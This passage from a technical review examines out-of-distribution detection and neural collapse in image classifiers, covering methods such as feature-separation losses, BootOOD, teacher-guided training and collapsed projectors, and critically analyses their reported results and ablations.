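Neural collapse leaves those directions free by concentrating familiar features in the class subspace. The main network in these experiments, a WideResNet, has 128 feature dimensions, so CIFAR-10 leaves at least 118 directions free and CIFAR-100 leaves at least 28. Collapse doesn't move novel inputs into them, so Wu and colleagues added a separation loss that does:

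$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sep}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\left|\langle z,\ \hat w_c\rangle\right|,$$

where $z$ is the outlier's feature and $\hat w_c$ the weight vector of class $c$, both rescaled to length one. Suppose that three weight vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. An outlier feature along one of them has cosines of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a loss of 0.67. Tilting it 60 degrees out of the plane halves the loss, and at right angles to the plane the loss is zero.

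A clustering loss, $-\langle z, \hat w_y\rangle$, pulls each familiar feature towards the weight vector of its own class $y$. The full objective is

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{Clu}}}_{\text{familiar images}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{Sep}}}_{\text{outliers}} .$$

The detection score is the maximum softmax probability plus the average absolute cosine with the weight vectors. The cosine term adds little, since an outlier at right angles to the weight vectors already has nearly uniform probabilities. Dropping the term raised FPR95 on CIFAR-100 only from 29.47% to 29.96%.

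The table gives the average FPR95 over five novel datasets for the CIFAR networks and four for the ImageNet networks. DAL is a variant of outlier exposure that adversarially alters the outliers' features to prepare the network for other kinds of novel input.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (maximum softmax) | 53.42% | 79.07% | – | – |
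| Outlier exposure | 3.36% | 37.77% | 59.66% | 57.51% |
| DAL | 2.69% | 31.47% | 59.39% | 56.67% |
| Separation and clustering added | 2.49% | 29.47% | 56.73% | 56.88% |

On CIFAR data, most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from including outliers in training. The two new losses add a further 8.3 points on CIFAR-100, or 6.8 when Wu and colleagues averaged five runs of each method. They add less than one point on CIFAR-10, where little error remained.

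On the ViT-B/16, which has fewer feature dimensions than classes, the method gained 0.6 points over outlier exposure, and DAL did slightly better. Wu and colleagues also tried a narrower CIFAR-100 network with 64 dimensions, where the gain fell to 2.2 points. Both results fit the idea that the method needs spare directions. But spare directions don't guarantee a large gain, since the ResNet-50 has more than a thousand and gained only 2.9 points.

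Detection improved less for novel inputs that resemble the training data. For the CIFAR-10 network, FPR95 was 24.60% on CIFAR-100 images, compared with 25.05% for outlier exposure, and 17.65% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 19.55%.

In the CIFAR-100 ablation, adding only the clustering loss to outlier exposure raised FPR95 from 37.77% to 39.91%. Adding only the separation loss lowered it to 33.30%, and adding both lowered it to 29.47%. Tightening the familiar classes therefore helped when the separation loss also kept outliers away, but seemed to hurt without it, much as centre loss did in Ray's experiments. The harm is uncertain because FPR95 for outlier exposure alone had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points between runs.

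The direction in which training pushes outliers also matters. When Wu and colleagues replaced the cosines with Euclidean distances, so that outliers moved away from the weight vectors in any direction, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 43.20%, worse than with outlier exposure and no feature loss.

### How much depends on the outliers

For the CIFAR networks, Wu and colleagues drew 300,000 outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of that collection, so the outliers resemble the familiar images in almost everything except content. For ImageNet, they used part of ImageNet-21K, its larger parent collection. A classifier for tissue slides would need an equally suitable set of outliers. Wu and colleagues did not test how the loss performs with a poorly matched set.

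Wang, Qin and colleagues retested the method with a ResNet-18 and got much worse results. Its accuracy was 86.06% on CIFAR-10 and 54.39% on CIFAR-100, where an ordinary network had 95.22% and 77.19%. For near novel inputs to the CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC was 89.10%, against 94.14% for plain outlier exposure. Wu and colleagues had reported an accuracy of 95.53% on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, and 76.10% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, slightly above the 76.04% with outlier exposure. Wang, Qin and colleagues list the method among those trained without outliers in one table and among those trained with them in another, so it is unclear which images it was trained on. The 23-point loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 is more likely due to the reimplementation than to the method.

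Wu and colleagues measured how well fine-tuning separates novel features from familiar ones, but did not report NC1 or the other collapse metrics before and after it. Fine-tuning reduced the average cosine between a novel feature and the weight vector of its predicted class from 0.47 to practically zero. The cosine with the nearest class mean fell only from 0.81 to 0.31 for novel features, and rose from 0.94 to 0.98 for familiar ones. The two measures differ because non-negative features can rarely be at right angles to a class mean. The fine-tuned network still uses some of the same features for novel and familiar images, but for novel images their contributions to the logits cancel.

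The method also uses the weight vectors to define the class subspace, and they may define it poorly if collapse fails. On a version of CIFAR-10 with very uneven class sizes, its average FPR95 was 17.73%, compared with 18.93% for outlier exposure, but it was six points worse on textures. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes learning the subspaces instead. It fits one to the familiar features and another to the outliers by minimising reconstruction error, the part of a feature that lies outside the subspace. A hinge loss penalises any feature that the opposing subspace reconstructs too well.

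### BootOOD: outliers made from familiar features

Right angles between novel and familiar features are hard to achieve when the inputs are similar, as wolves and dogs are. *BootOOD* uses a weaker target, which is for novel features to be shorter than familiar ones when measured from the global mean. The method also needs no outlier images.

Its substitutes are mixtures of two familiar features from different classes. If the centred class means form a simplex ETF and have length $m$, a mixture of two of them with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ has squared length

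$$m^2\left[1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\frac{C}{C-1}\right],$$

which is always less than $m^2$. With ten classes, the midpoint of two class means has a length of $0.67m$. Mixtures therefore lie between the classes and closer to the centre, which is where Wang, Qin and colleagues expect near novel inputs to be.

The training procedure has six steps.

1. Train the classifier with cross-entropy beyond the point of zero training error. During this warm-up, keep running averages of the global mean $\mu$ and of the familiar features' distance from it, $r_{\text{ref}}$.
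2. In each later batch, pick pairs of features from different classes and mix them with a random $\lambda$. Rescale each mixture to length one.
3. Assign each mixture at random to one of four shells, which are target distances $\rho_s$ from the mean, all smaller than $r_{\text{ref}}$.
4. Train a small auxiliary head to predict the shell from the mixture, and add the penalty $(\|\tilde h-\mu\|-\rho_s)^2$, where $\tilde h$ is the rescaled mixture.
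5. Add a separation loss like that of Wu and colleagues, computed on the mixtures, without letting it change the classifier weights directly.
6. After training, discard the head and apply a standard detection score to the network.

As published, steps 2 to 4 do not match the motivation well. The derivation predicts that mixtures are shorter, but rescaling them to length one removes this difference, so a mixture's distance from $\mu$ depends only on its direction. The shell is also drawn at random after the mixture is made, so the head can do no better than give each shell a probability of one quarter. The distance penalty, averaged over the random shells, pulls every mixture towards the same intermediate distance. The code may differ from the description.

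The separation loss also conflicts with collapse. A mixture of two collapsed features lies inside the class subspace, so it can become orthogonal to the class weights only if the familiar features leave that subspace too. Training uses no novel images, so any effect on real novel inputs comes from how the losses change the features of familiar ones.

### BootOOD's results

Wang, Qin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks and evaluated them on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The table shows AUROC on near novel inputs, averaged over three seeds. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

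| Familiar data | Best score on an ordinary network | BootOOD | Score used with BootOOD | Accuracy, ordinary → BootOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.52% (NECO) | 92.40% | Feature length | 95.22% → 95.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.56% (largest logit) | 83.09% | Softmax entropy | 77.19% → 78.89% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% (maximum softmax) | 84.16% | Maximum softmax | 86.37% → 86.60% |

The gains are between 0.8 and 1.5 points, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the gain is smaller than NECO's standard deviation between seeds, which is 2.63 points. Outlier exposure, which uses real images, reached 94.14% on CIFAR-10.

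The paper uses a different score for each dataset because no single score worked on all three. Feature length, which the training is meant to control, had an AUROC of 92.40% on CIFAR-10, 74.75% on ImageNet-200 and 43.09% on CIFAR-100, which is worse than chance. The CIFAR-100 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's plots for that dataset, in which familiar features are longer than novel ones with only a narrow overlap. Wang, Qin and colleagues write that they chose the score on familiar validation data alone, but measuring how well a score separates familiar from novel inputs requires both kinds. Taking the best of five scores for each dataset probably makes the method look better than it is.

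Far novelty is not a consistent strength either. On ImageNet-200, BootOOD's AUROC was 89.32%, below the 90.13% of maximum softmax on the ordinary network.

In ablations on CIFAR-100, AUROC fell by 4.2 points without the shell losses, 2.6 without the warm-up and 0.7 without the separation loss. The paper treats the warm-up result as evidence that collapse has to come first, but it reports no collapse metric before or after the later training. It states only that collapse typically appears after about 70 epochs on CIFAR-10, 80 on CIFAR-100 and 100 on ImageNet-200. A network without the warm-up also has less time to learn the classes undisturbed, which could explain the drop equally well.

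### Teacher-guided training for a single domain

The third substitute for novel inputs is knowledge from another network. Yang, Kar and colleagues designed this method for classifiers whose training images all come from one domain. They argue that training on a single domain suppresses the residual subspace in which an image from outside that domain would show up.

They illustrate the suppression with a linear network. Let each input be $x = y\,a + s$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes features $z = Ax$ and classifies them with a weight vector, and weight decay penalises both. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions other than $a$ adds to the penalty without helping to predict the label, so the best $A$ ignores those directions. For an input that differs from a familiar one by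 a shift $\delta$ at right angles to $a$,

$$A(x+\delta) = Ax .$$

For example, if $a = (1, 0)$, the familiar input $(1, 0)$ and a foreign input $(1, 50)$ have the same feature. In this linear case, the training loss does determine the features of novel inputs, and it makes them coincide with those of familiar ones. Deep networks need not behave this way, and the group found some residual signal in most of its own networks.

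The ordinary ResNet-50 networks were strongly collapsed on several datasets. Variance within classes made up 0.9% of feature variance for colon tissue, 2.0% for food and 2.8% for clothing, but 77% for garbage and 90% for rocks.

Teacher-guided training preserves more of the variation within classes by making the network predict it. The teacher is DINOv2, with its weights frozen.

1. Compute the teacher's feature $u(x)$ for each training image, the mean $\bar u$ over all images, and the mean for each class.
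2. Subtract $\bar u$ and remove the directions that the centred class means span. With $P$ the projection onto those directions, what remains is the residual $r(x) = (I-P)(u(x)-\bar u)$.
3. Attach a small head $g$ to the network being trained, the student, and have it predict the residual from the student's feature $h(x)$. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\left[1-\cos\big(g(h(x)),\ r(x)\big)\right], \qquad \lambda = 1 .$$

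4. After training, discard the teacher and the head.

The second term directly counteracts collapse. Step 2 removes the class means, so the residuals within each class average to zero. Knowing only an image's class therefore barely helps predict its residual, and a student with completely collapsed features could hardly reduce the term. To reduce it further, the student has to preserve differences between images of the same class, such as texture or lighting.

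The method needs no outlier images and adds no computation at test time, although the student benefits from what the teacher learned from its own large training set. The table gives the FPR95 of ResNet-50 students, averaged over eight single-domain datasets. Following the convention of Zhang and colleagues, FPR95 here measures how often familiar images are rejected.

| Score | Other domains, ordinary | Other domains, guided | Held-out classes, ordinary | Held-out classes, guided |
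|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 51.31% | 42.18% | 73.01% | 66.72% |
| Energy | 52.69% | 41.73% | 73.92% | 67.48% |
| NCI | 44.77% | 28.14% | 76.48% | 71.26% |
| Nearest neighbours | 34.98% | 22.71% | 70.28% | 68.39% |
| ViM | 26.43% | 15.65% | 70.12% | 60.68% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 13.94% | 70.12% | 59.07% |
| Mahalanobis on frozen DINOv2 | 1.09% | – | 81.21% | – |

Every score improved on average in both settings. The paper's abstract and text report a 12.87-point drop for nearest neighbours on other domains, but its table implies 12.27.

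With Mahalanobis distance, guidance closes a little under half of the gap between the ordinary network and the teacher on images from other domains. If DINOv2 can be run at test time, the domain filter from the group's previous paper is probably the better choice for rejecting foreign images, since it made far fewer errors on a similar set of datasets. The teacher alone is poor at detecting held-out classes. The guided student is the best of these options for that task, but it still rejects 59% of familiar images when set to catch 95% of the novel ones.

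Guidance helped much less when the student was itself a DINOv2 network. Mahalanobis FPR95 on other domains fell only from 22.30% to 21.46%. Yang, Kar and colleagues suggest that a student with the same starting weights as the teacher has little to learn from it.

Accuracy rose on average. It went from 66.5% to 74.2% on rocks and from 52.9% to 57.8% on food, stayed within 0.2 points on four datasets, and fell from 84.8% to 80.7% on yoga poses. The guidance strength $\lambda$ also has to be chosen carefully. On satellite images, the energy score's FPR95 for other domains was 21.3% at $\lambda=0.5$, 10.3% at $\lambda=1$ and 23.1% at $\lambda=1.5$. Mahalanobis distance varied much less, with an FPR95 between 1.8% and 4.8% for all four values tested.

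Yang, Kar and colleagues measured the effective rank of the features before and after guidance. It rose from 5.2 to 12.1 for colon tissue, from 65 to 117 for food and from 4.5 to 47 for yoga, but fell from 79 to 65 for garbage. These measurements confirm that guidance usually spreads the features over more directions, but not that this spread causes the improvement in detection. The teacher also supplies knowledge about many domains, and no experiment separates the two effects, for example by having the student predict residuals from a randomly initialised teacher.

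Supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together, had a Mahalanobis FPR95 of 32.02% on other domains, worse than the 25.55% of ordinary training. This suggests that collapse is part of the problem.

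## Collapsing some layers and not others

Centre loss, feature separation and teacher guidance all shape a single feature vector, the one just before the last layer. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan argue that one vector is not enough for a network that keeps encountering new classes. Such a network should both detect unfamiliar classes and have features from which it can learn them once they are labelled. They claim that stronger collapse in a layer makes novel inputs easier to detect but the layer's features less useful for learning new classes. Their network therefore keeps features spread out in its earlier layers and collapses them in the last few.

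### The tunnel effect

The claim about learning new classes, or transfer, builds on earlier work with linear probes. To probe a layer, researchers freeze the network, compute that layer's features for labelled images of the new classes, and train a linear classifier on those features. The classifier's test error measures how well the features separate the new classes.

*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) trained fully connected networks, a VGG-19 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and probed them with ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy on the new classes peaked at an intermediate layer and fell in the layers after it. The numerical rank of the features, roughly the number of directions in which they vary, fell over the same later layers, which are called the tunnel.

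The original definition places the start of the tunnel at the first layer where a probe for the *familiar* classes reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy (85.5% if the final accuracy is 90%). *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), an earlier paper from Harun's group, criticizes this definition for ignoring the new classes, and measures the tunnel by accuracy on those instead. It also shows that the tunnel depends on the training images. When two identical 17-layer VGG networks learned the same dataset at different resolutions, the tunnel covered layers 9 to 16 at 32×32 pixels but only 13 to 16 at 224×224. The paper concludes that the effect is not universal, and that high-resolution training sets with many classes greatly reduce it.

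Neural collapse may explain the tunnel. If a layer keeps only what separates ten classes, its features vary in only nine directions, and those directions may not capture a detail that matters for a new task, such as petal shape. Hui and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments and the cascading collapse they observed support this explanation.

### An encoder and a projector

Harun and colleagues insert extra layers, which they call a projector, between an ordinary image network (the encoder) and the linear classifier. They use the whole network to classify images and detect novel ones, but only the encoder's features to learn new classes.

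Two changes are meant to keep the encoder's features spread out. The first is an entropy regulariser on its last layer. The second replaces batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from a whole batch of images, with group normalisation, which uses only the image itself. Batch statistics come from familiar images and are expected to suit new classes badly. Group normalisation is combined with weight standardisation, which rescales each filter's weights to mean zero and variance one.

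The projector has two layers with a ReLU between them. For VGG17 and the ResNets, the layers turn 512 numbers into 2,048 and back into 512. The projector's weights form a simplex ETF and stay frozen, and its outputs have length one, following Haas and colleagues. The classifier on top learns as usual, with a label smoothing of 0.1, because earlier work found that smoothing strengthens collapse.

The training loss is

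$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \min_{i\neq n}\|\bar z_n-\bar z_i\|,$$

where $\bar z_n$ is the encoder's feature for image $n$ in a batch of $N$, rescaled to length one, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. A feature whose nearest neighbour in the batch is 0.5 away contributes 0.69 to the sum, and one whose nearest neighbour is 0.05 away contributes 3.0. Halving the distance always adds the same amount, so the loss pushes hardest on features that almost coincide.

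The regulariser does not use labels, but it acts mainly on the spread within classes. A batch of 512 images from 100 classes contains about five images per class, so the nearest neighbour of a collapsed feature almost always comes from an image of the same class.

### Why entropy opposes collapse

The regulariser is an estimate of differential entropy, which measures how spread out a continuous distribution is:

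$$H(p) = -\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz .$$

The differential entropy of a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ is $1.42+\log\sigma$, which is 1.42 for $\sigma=1$ and −3.19 for $\sigma=0.01$. Unlike the entropy of a label, it can be negative and has no lower limit.

Harun and colleagues state as a proposition that if the features of each class concentrate around a single point, the entropy of all the features together goes to minus infinity. This is because the total entropy exceeds the average entropy of the classes by at most the entropy of the class label, which is 4.6 nats for 100 equally common classes. If the entropy of every class falls without limit, so must the total. A loss that rewards high entropy therefore becomes infinite at complete collapse.

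The proposition needs a slightly stronger assumption than the one they state. They assume only that each class's distribution converges to a point, which still allows a shrinking fraction of the features to scatter so widely that the entropy stays high. If the variance within each class goes to zero, as NC1 requires, the result holds, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance.

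Lower entropy does not always mean more collapse, because entropy also falls when all features shrink. Multiplying a $d$-dimensional feature by a constant $a$ changes its entropy by $d\log|a|$. Halving every feature in 512 dimensions therefore lowers the entropy by about 355 nats, yet the NC1 metric stays the same. Without normalisation, a network could satisfy the regulariser by making all its features longer, without changing how tightly the classes cluster. Rescaling the features to length one prevents this. Harun and colleagues give a different reason for rescaling, that a few very long features would distort the distances between pairs.

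In their experiments, the regulariser had the intended effect on the encoder. It raised the NC1 of a VGG17 encoder from 1.308 to 2.175 and cut the probe error on new classes from 44.56% to 41.85%. In a smaller experiment with ten ImageNet classes and no projector, strengthening the regulariser by raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 cut the probe error from 77.78% to 64.96%, but increased the error on the familiar classes from 9.2% to 12.8%.

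### Results for encoder and projector

The familiar data were ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and 126,689 training images. Each network trained for 100 epochs with AdamW at 224×224 pixels. Eight other datasets served both as novel inputs for detection and as new classes for the probes. They were NINCO (objects not in ImageNet), ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes), CIFAR-100, STL-10, and collections of flowers, birds, aircraft and pets. The detection score was energy, and FPR95 is the share of novel images the detector accepts. The encoder has no logits, so its energy scores presumably come from a linear classifier trained on its features.

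The table gives averages over the eight datasets for three of the five architectures. "Ordinary" is a network without the regulariser or the projector.

| Network | Features | NC1 | FPR95 | Probe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Ordinary | 0.766 | 94.92% | 49.54% |
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.175 | 87.62% | 41.85% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.393 | 65.10% | 66.36% |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 1.110 | 97.40% | 49.42% |
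| ResNet18 | Encoder | 1.762 | 86.17% | 47.72% |
| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.341 | 69.70% | 63.08% |
| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary | 2.467 | 90.17% | 52.68% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.769 | 90.89% | 52.63% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.748 | 83.16% | 63.53% |

In every modified network, including ResNet34 and ViT-Small, the projector is more collapsed than the encoder, detects novel inputs better and transfers worse. On VGG17 the projector detected novel inputs better than the encoder on all eight datasets. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 was 98.14% for the encoder and 48.23% for the projector. The smallest was on aircraft, where both wrongly accepted about 99% of the images. The modifications reduced accuracy on ImageNet-100 by less than one percentage point.

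Harun and colleagues define the task as having no shared classes, but some of the datasets share classes with ImageNet-100. CIFAR-100 includes keyboards and pickup trucks, and the pet photographs include boxers and Chihuahuas. A detector is right to accept these images, but FPR95 counts them as errors. The overlap affects the encoder and the projector alike, so it probably raises all the figures without favouring either.

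Harun and colleagues also compared the layers of VGG17 and found, using four novel datasets, that NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with probe error. But besides differing in collapse, deeper layers separate the familiar classes better than earlier ones, which by itself should help a score based on logits.

Before computing the correlations, they rescaled the errors on each dataset so that the best layer got 0 and the worst got 1. This puts the datasets on a common scale but hides how large the differences between layers are. If the encoder and the projector were the only two layers, the gap on aircraft photographs (99.70% against 99.04%) would count as much as the 50-point gap on CIFAR-100.

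### Ordinary networks at chance

The method lowered FPR95 by 29.8 points on VGG17 and 27.7 on ResNet18 compared with ordinary networks. These gains are weaker evidence than they look, because the ordinary networks had FPR95 values between 90% and 97%, and a random score gets 95%. In two places, the table also contradicts the claim that collapse improves detection. The VGG17 and ResNet18 encoders are less collapsed than the ordinary networks but detect novel inputs better. On ViT-Tiny, even the projector is less collapsed than the ordinary network (NC1 of 2.748 against 2.467), yet its FPR95 is seven points lower.

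The energy score itself may be one reason the baselines are poor. With 100 classes and label smoothing of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln 901 \approx 6.8$. If the other logits all equal $\ell$, a familiar image has an energy score of $\ell + 6.9$. A novel image whose logits all equal $m$ has a score of $m + 4.6$. The familiar image scores higher only if $\ell$ is less than 2.3 below $m$, and the training loss does not control either level.

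Harun and colleagues measure NC4 as $\|b+W\mu_G\|$, the length of the vector of average logits over the training images. It is 37.5 for the ordinary VGG17 and 0.3 for the projector version. Spread evenly over 100 classes, a length of 37.5 puts each class's average logit about 3.7 above or below zero. If the averages are all below zero, familiar images would score about 3.1, while a novel image with all its logits at zero would score 4.6 and look more familiar.

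This is a conjecture, because the metric doesn't show the sign, and it cannot explain ViT-Tiny, whose ordinary version has an NC4 of only 1.0. If it is right, some of the improvement comes from removing a shared offset in the logits, which has nothing to do with how tight the classes are. Maximum softmax probability ignores such an offset, so testing that score on the same networks would help show whether the conjecture is right.

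Harun and colleagues' conference poster adds a comparison with NECO, a stronger baseline than energy alone. They report outperforming NECO in every setting.

The choice of score may also explain a conflict with Jimenez and Katzfuss, who detected novel inputs better at an earlier, less collapsed layer of a VGG-16. Their density score, unlike the energy score, can use variation that does not affect the logits. The experiments on ImageNet-100 do not include a density or distance score.

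### Ten versions of one network

The ablations in Harun and colleagues' appendix allow a more direct test because they change one part of the VGG17 design at a time and keep the data fixed. The table lists the versions from the most collapsed projector to the least.

| Version of VGG17 | Projector NC1 | Projector FPR95 | Encoder NC1 | Encoder probe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier also a frozen ETF | 0.088 | 69.49% | 3.794 | 57.42% |
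| No entropy regulariser | 0.260 | 67.46% | 1.308 | 44.56% |
| Projector twice as wide | 0.320 | 69.73% | 2.341 | 43.33% |
| Batch normalisation | 0.372 | 69.47% | 1.401 | 51.96% |
| One-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.37% | 1.673 | 45.37% |
| **Final design** | 0.393 | 65.10% | 2.175 | 41.85% |
| Regulariser twice as strong | 0.428 | 65.87% | 2.861 | 42.62% |
| Squared-error loss | 0.469 | 71.84% | 2.267 | 59.56% |
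| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.00% | 13.953 | 39.38% |
| Projector outputs not normalised | 0.579 | 68.93% | 1.788 | – |

Five versions have a more collapsed projector than the final design, and all five detect novel inputs worse. The rank correlation between projector NC1 and FPR95 over the ten versions is 0.07, so the degree of collapse is almost unrelated to detection among these networks. The differences between neighbouring rows may be partly noise, since each row gives a single value without the variation between training runs. But the gap between the one-layer projector and the final design is too large to be noise. Their NC1 is almost the same, but the one-layer projector's FPR95 is 22 points higher. The one-layer projector also detects novel inputs slightly worse than its own, much less collapsed encoder (FPR95 of 87.37% against 86.55%).

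Adding the regulariser weakened collapse in the projector, raising the measure from 0.260 to 0.393, and improved detection by 2.4 points. Harun and colleagues rightly present this as a success of the regulariser, but it is also another counterexample to their claim that more collapse means better detection.

Averages over datasets also hide large changes on individual datasets. The version with a frozen classifier, which had the most collapsed projector, accepted 26.45% of CIFAR-100 images as familiar, compared with 48.23% for the final design. But it accepted 73.04% of flowers, compared with 42.35%, and 96.05% of pets, compared with 76.32%. A single NC1 value describes only the familiar classes, so it cannot predict which novel datasets will become easier or harder to detect.

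### What the frozen projector does

According to Harun and colleagues, freezing the projector's weights as a simplex ETF induces collapse. Each layer uses the matrix

$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{D-1}}\left(I_D-\frac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}_D\mathbf{1}_D^\top\right),$$

where $D$ is the number of outputs, $I_D$ the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}_D$ a column of ones. Multiplying a feature by this matrix subtracts the average of its entries from every entry and then rescales the result slightly. For $D=3$, the feature $(4,1,1)$ becomes $(2.45,-1.22,-1.22)$. For $D=512$, the scale factor is 1.001. Two features that differ before such a layer therefore differ by almost as much after it, unless they differ only by a constant added to every entry.

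So the layer does not collapse anything by itself. Its frame also has one vector for each output, not one for each of the 100 classes, so it does not fix where the class means go. Training still has to arrange them into the simplex in NC2.

The formula gives a square matrix, which fits the one-layer projector (512 numbers in, 512 out). The two-layer projector has rectangular layers, so it needs an adapted form. If the one-layer projector follows the formula, it does little beyond rescaling features to length one, which would explain why it detects novel inputs about as well as its encoder. Its lower NC1 would then come mostly from removing differences in length. The two-layer projector also has a ReLU between its layers, which may matter more for detection than the frame.

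Freezing the projector affects how the encoder learns. A trainable projector can do much of the collapsing, and with one the encoder's NC1 was 13.953. With a frozen projector, the encoder had to produce features that were already well arranged, and its NC1 was 2.175. Freezing lowered FPR95 from 74.00% to 65.10% and classification error on ImageNet-100 from 15.10% to 12.62%, but it raised the encoder's probe error from 39.38% to 41.85%.

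Harun and colleagues cite this 2.47-point increase as a sign that the frozen projector hinders transfer as intended. However, the increase is in the encoder, which is meant to transfer well. The projector's probe error fell from 67.83% to 66.36%.

### Transfer and group normalisation

The evidence that collapse harms transfer is somewhat better. The encoder trained with a trainable projector is the least collapsed in the table and has the lowest probe error. Over the nine versions with a reported probe error, the rank correlation between encoder NC1 and probe error is −0.28, which is in the expected direction but weak. It is −0.79 without the squared-error and frozen-classifier versions, which both have spread-out encoders and poor transfer. There is some reason to exclude those two, since they change the training objective or the classifier, but an exclusion chosen after seeing the results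 deserves little weight.

The comparison between encoder and projector may also favour the encoder for a reason unrelated to collapse. For convolutional layers, Harun and colleagues average each channel over a 2×2 grid of image regions before probing. A layer with 512 channels then gives the probe 2,048 numbers, while the projector gives it only 512, which don't record where in the image a pattern appeared. If they probed the encoder this way, part of its 24.5-point advantage on VGG17 comes from the larger input.

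Group normalisation improved transfer more than any other change designed to help the encoder. Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation and weight standardisation lowered the encoder's probe error from 51.96% to 41.85% and raised its NC1 from 1.401 to 2.175. The entropy regulariser improved transfer by 2.7 points. The new normalisation also improved detection by 4.4 points on average, mostly because of CIFAR-100, where the projector's FPR95 fell from 74.62% to 48.23%.

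The version with batch normalisation transferred worse than the ordinary VGG17 (51.96% against 49.54%), even though it had both the regulariser and the projector. It is unclear which normalisation the ordinary networks used. If they used batch normalisation, the switch to group normalisation accounts for the entire transfer gain on VGG17, and the gain would be evidence about normalisation more than about collapse. The gain over the ordinary network was smaller on the other architectures, at 1.7 points for ResNet18 and 0.05 for ViT-Tiny.

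## Does the degree of collapse predict detection?

Among the ten versions of VGG17 that Harun and colleagues trained, the projector's degree of collapse was almost unrelated to how well it detected novel inputs. A collapse metric that predicted detection would be useful because measuring it takes only familiar images, and nobody knows in advance which novel inputs a deployed model will receive.

Two larger studies looked for a link between the degree of collapse and detection. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) used collapse metrics to choose a detector for a given network. *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues, 2024) used NC1 to explain when a wide network detects novel inputs better than a narrow one.

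### Twenty-two detectors on 376 networks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier evaluated 280 VGG-13 networks trained from scratch, 40 ViTs pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, and 56 ResNet-18s held back for a final test. The familiar data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and SuperCIFAR-100, which is CIFAR-100 with its 20 superclasses as labels. Training methods also varied, including one that adds a head to estimate the probability of the true class, one that gives the network stronger hints about the label when its confidence is lower, and one that adds an "abstain" class.

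The six novel datasets were house numbers, textures and four sets of scenes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted them into near, mid and far by their distance from the familiar data in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. None of the six belongs to the near group that Zhang and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, so even the "near" results provide little evidence about novel classes that resemble the familiar ones as closely as those in CIFAR-100 do.

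The two measures, AURC and AUGRC, come from selective classification, where a system answers only the inputs it is most confident about. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Every answer to a novel input counts as wrong. AURC is the area under the curve of risk against coverage. AUGRC replaces risk with the share of *all* inputs that the system answers wrongly, so that a few confident errors do not dominate the area. Lower is better for both.

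For example, suppose a detector ranks four inputs by confidence, and from most to least confident they are familiar, novel, familiar and novel. As coverage grows from one input to four, the risk is 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, which averages 0.33. The share of all inputs that are accepted errors is 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which averages 0.25.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare novel inputs only with familiar images that the network classifies correctly, so the errors are exactly the novel inputs. If these make up a share $\pi$ of a large test set, then

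$$\text{AUGRC} = \pi(1-\pi)\,(1-\text{AUROC}) + \frac{\pi^2}{2}.$$

For one network and one novel dataset, AUGRC therefore ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC.

### Which detectors win

For each setting, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the detectors and identified the group statistically indistinguishable from the best one. The table lists the detectors that appeared in these groups most consistently.

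| Novel inputs | VGG-13, trained from scratch | ViT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, largest logit | No consistent winner |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual length, ViM |

CTM is the largest cosine between a feature and a class weight vector. fDBD is the average distance from the feature to the decision boundaries, divided by the feature's distance from the global mean. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to the nearest training features. Kernel PCA error measures how much of a feature lies outside a curved version of the leading subspace. pNML estimates how easily refitting the last layer could change the prediction.

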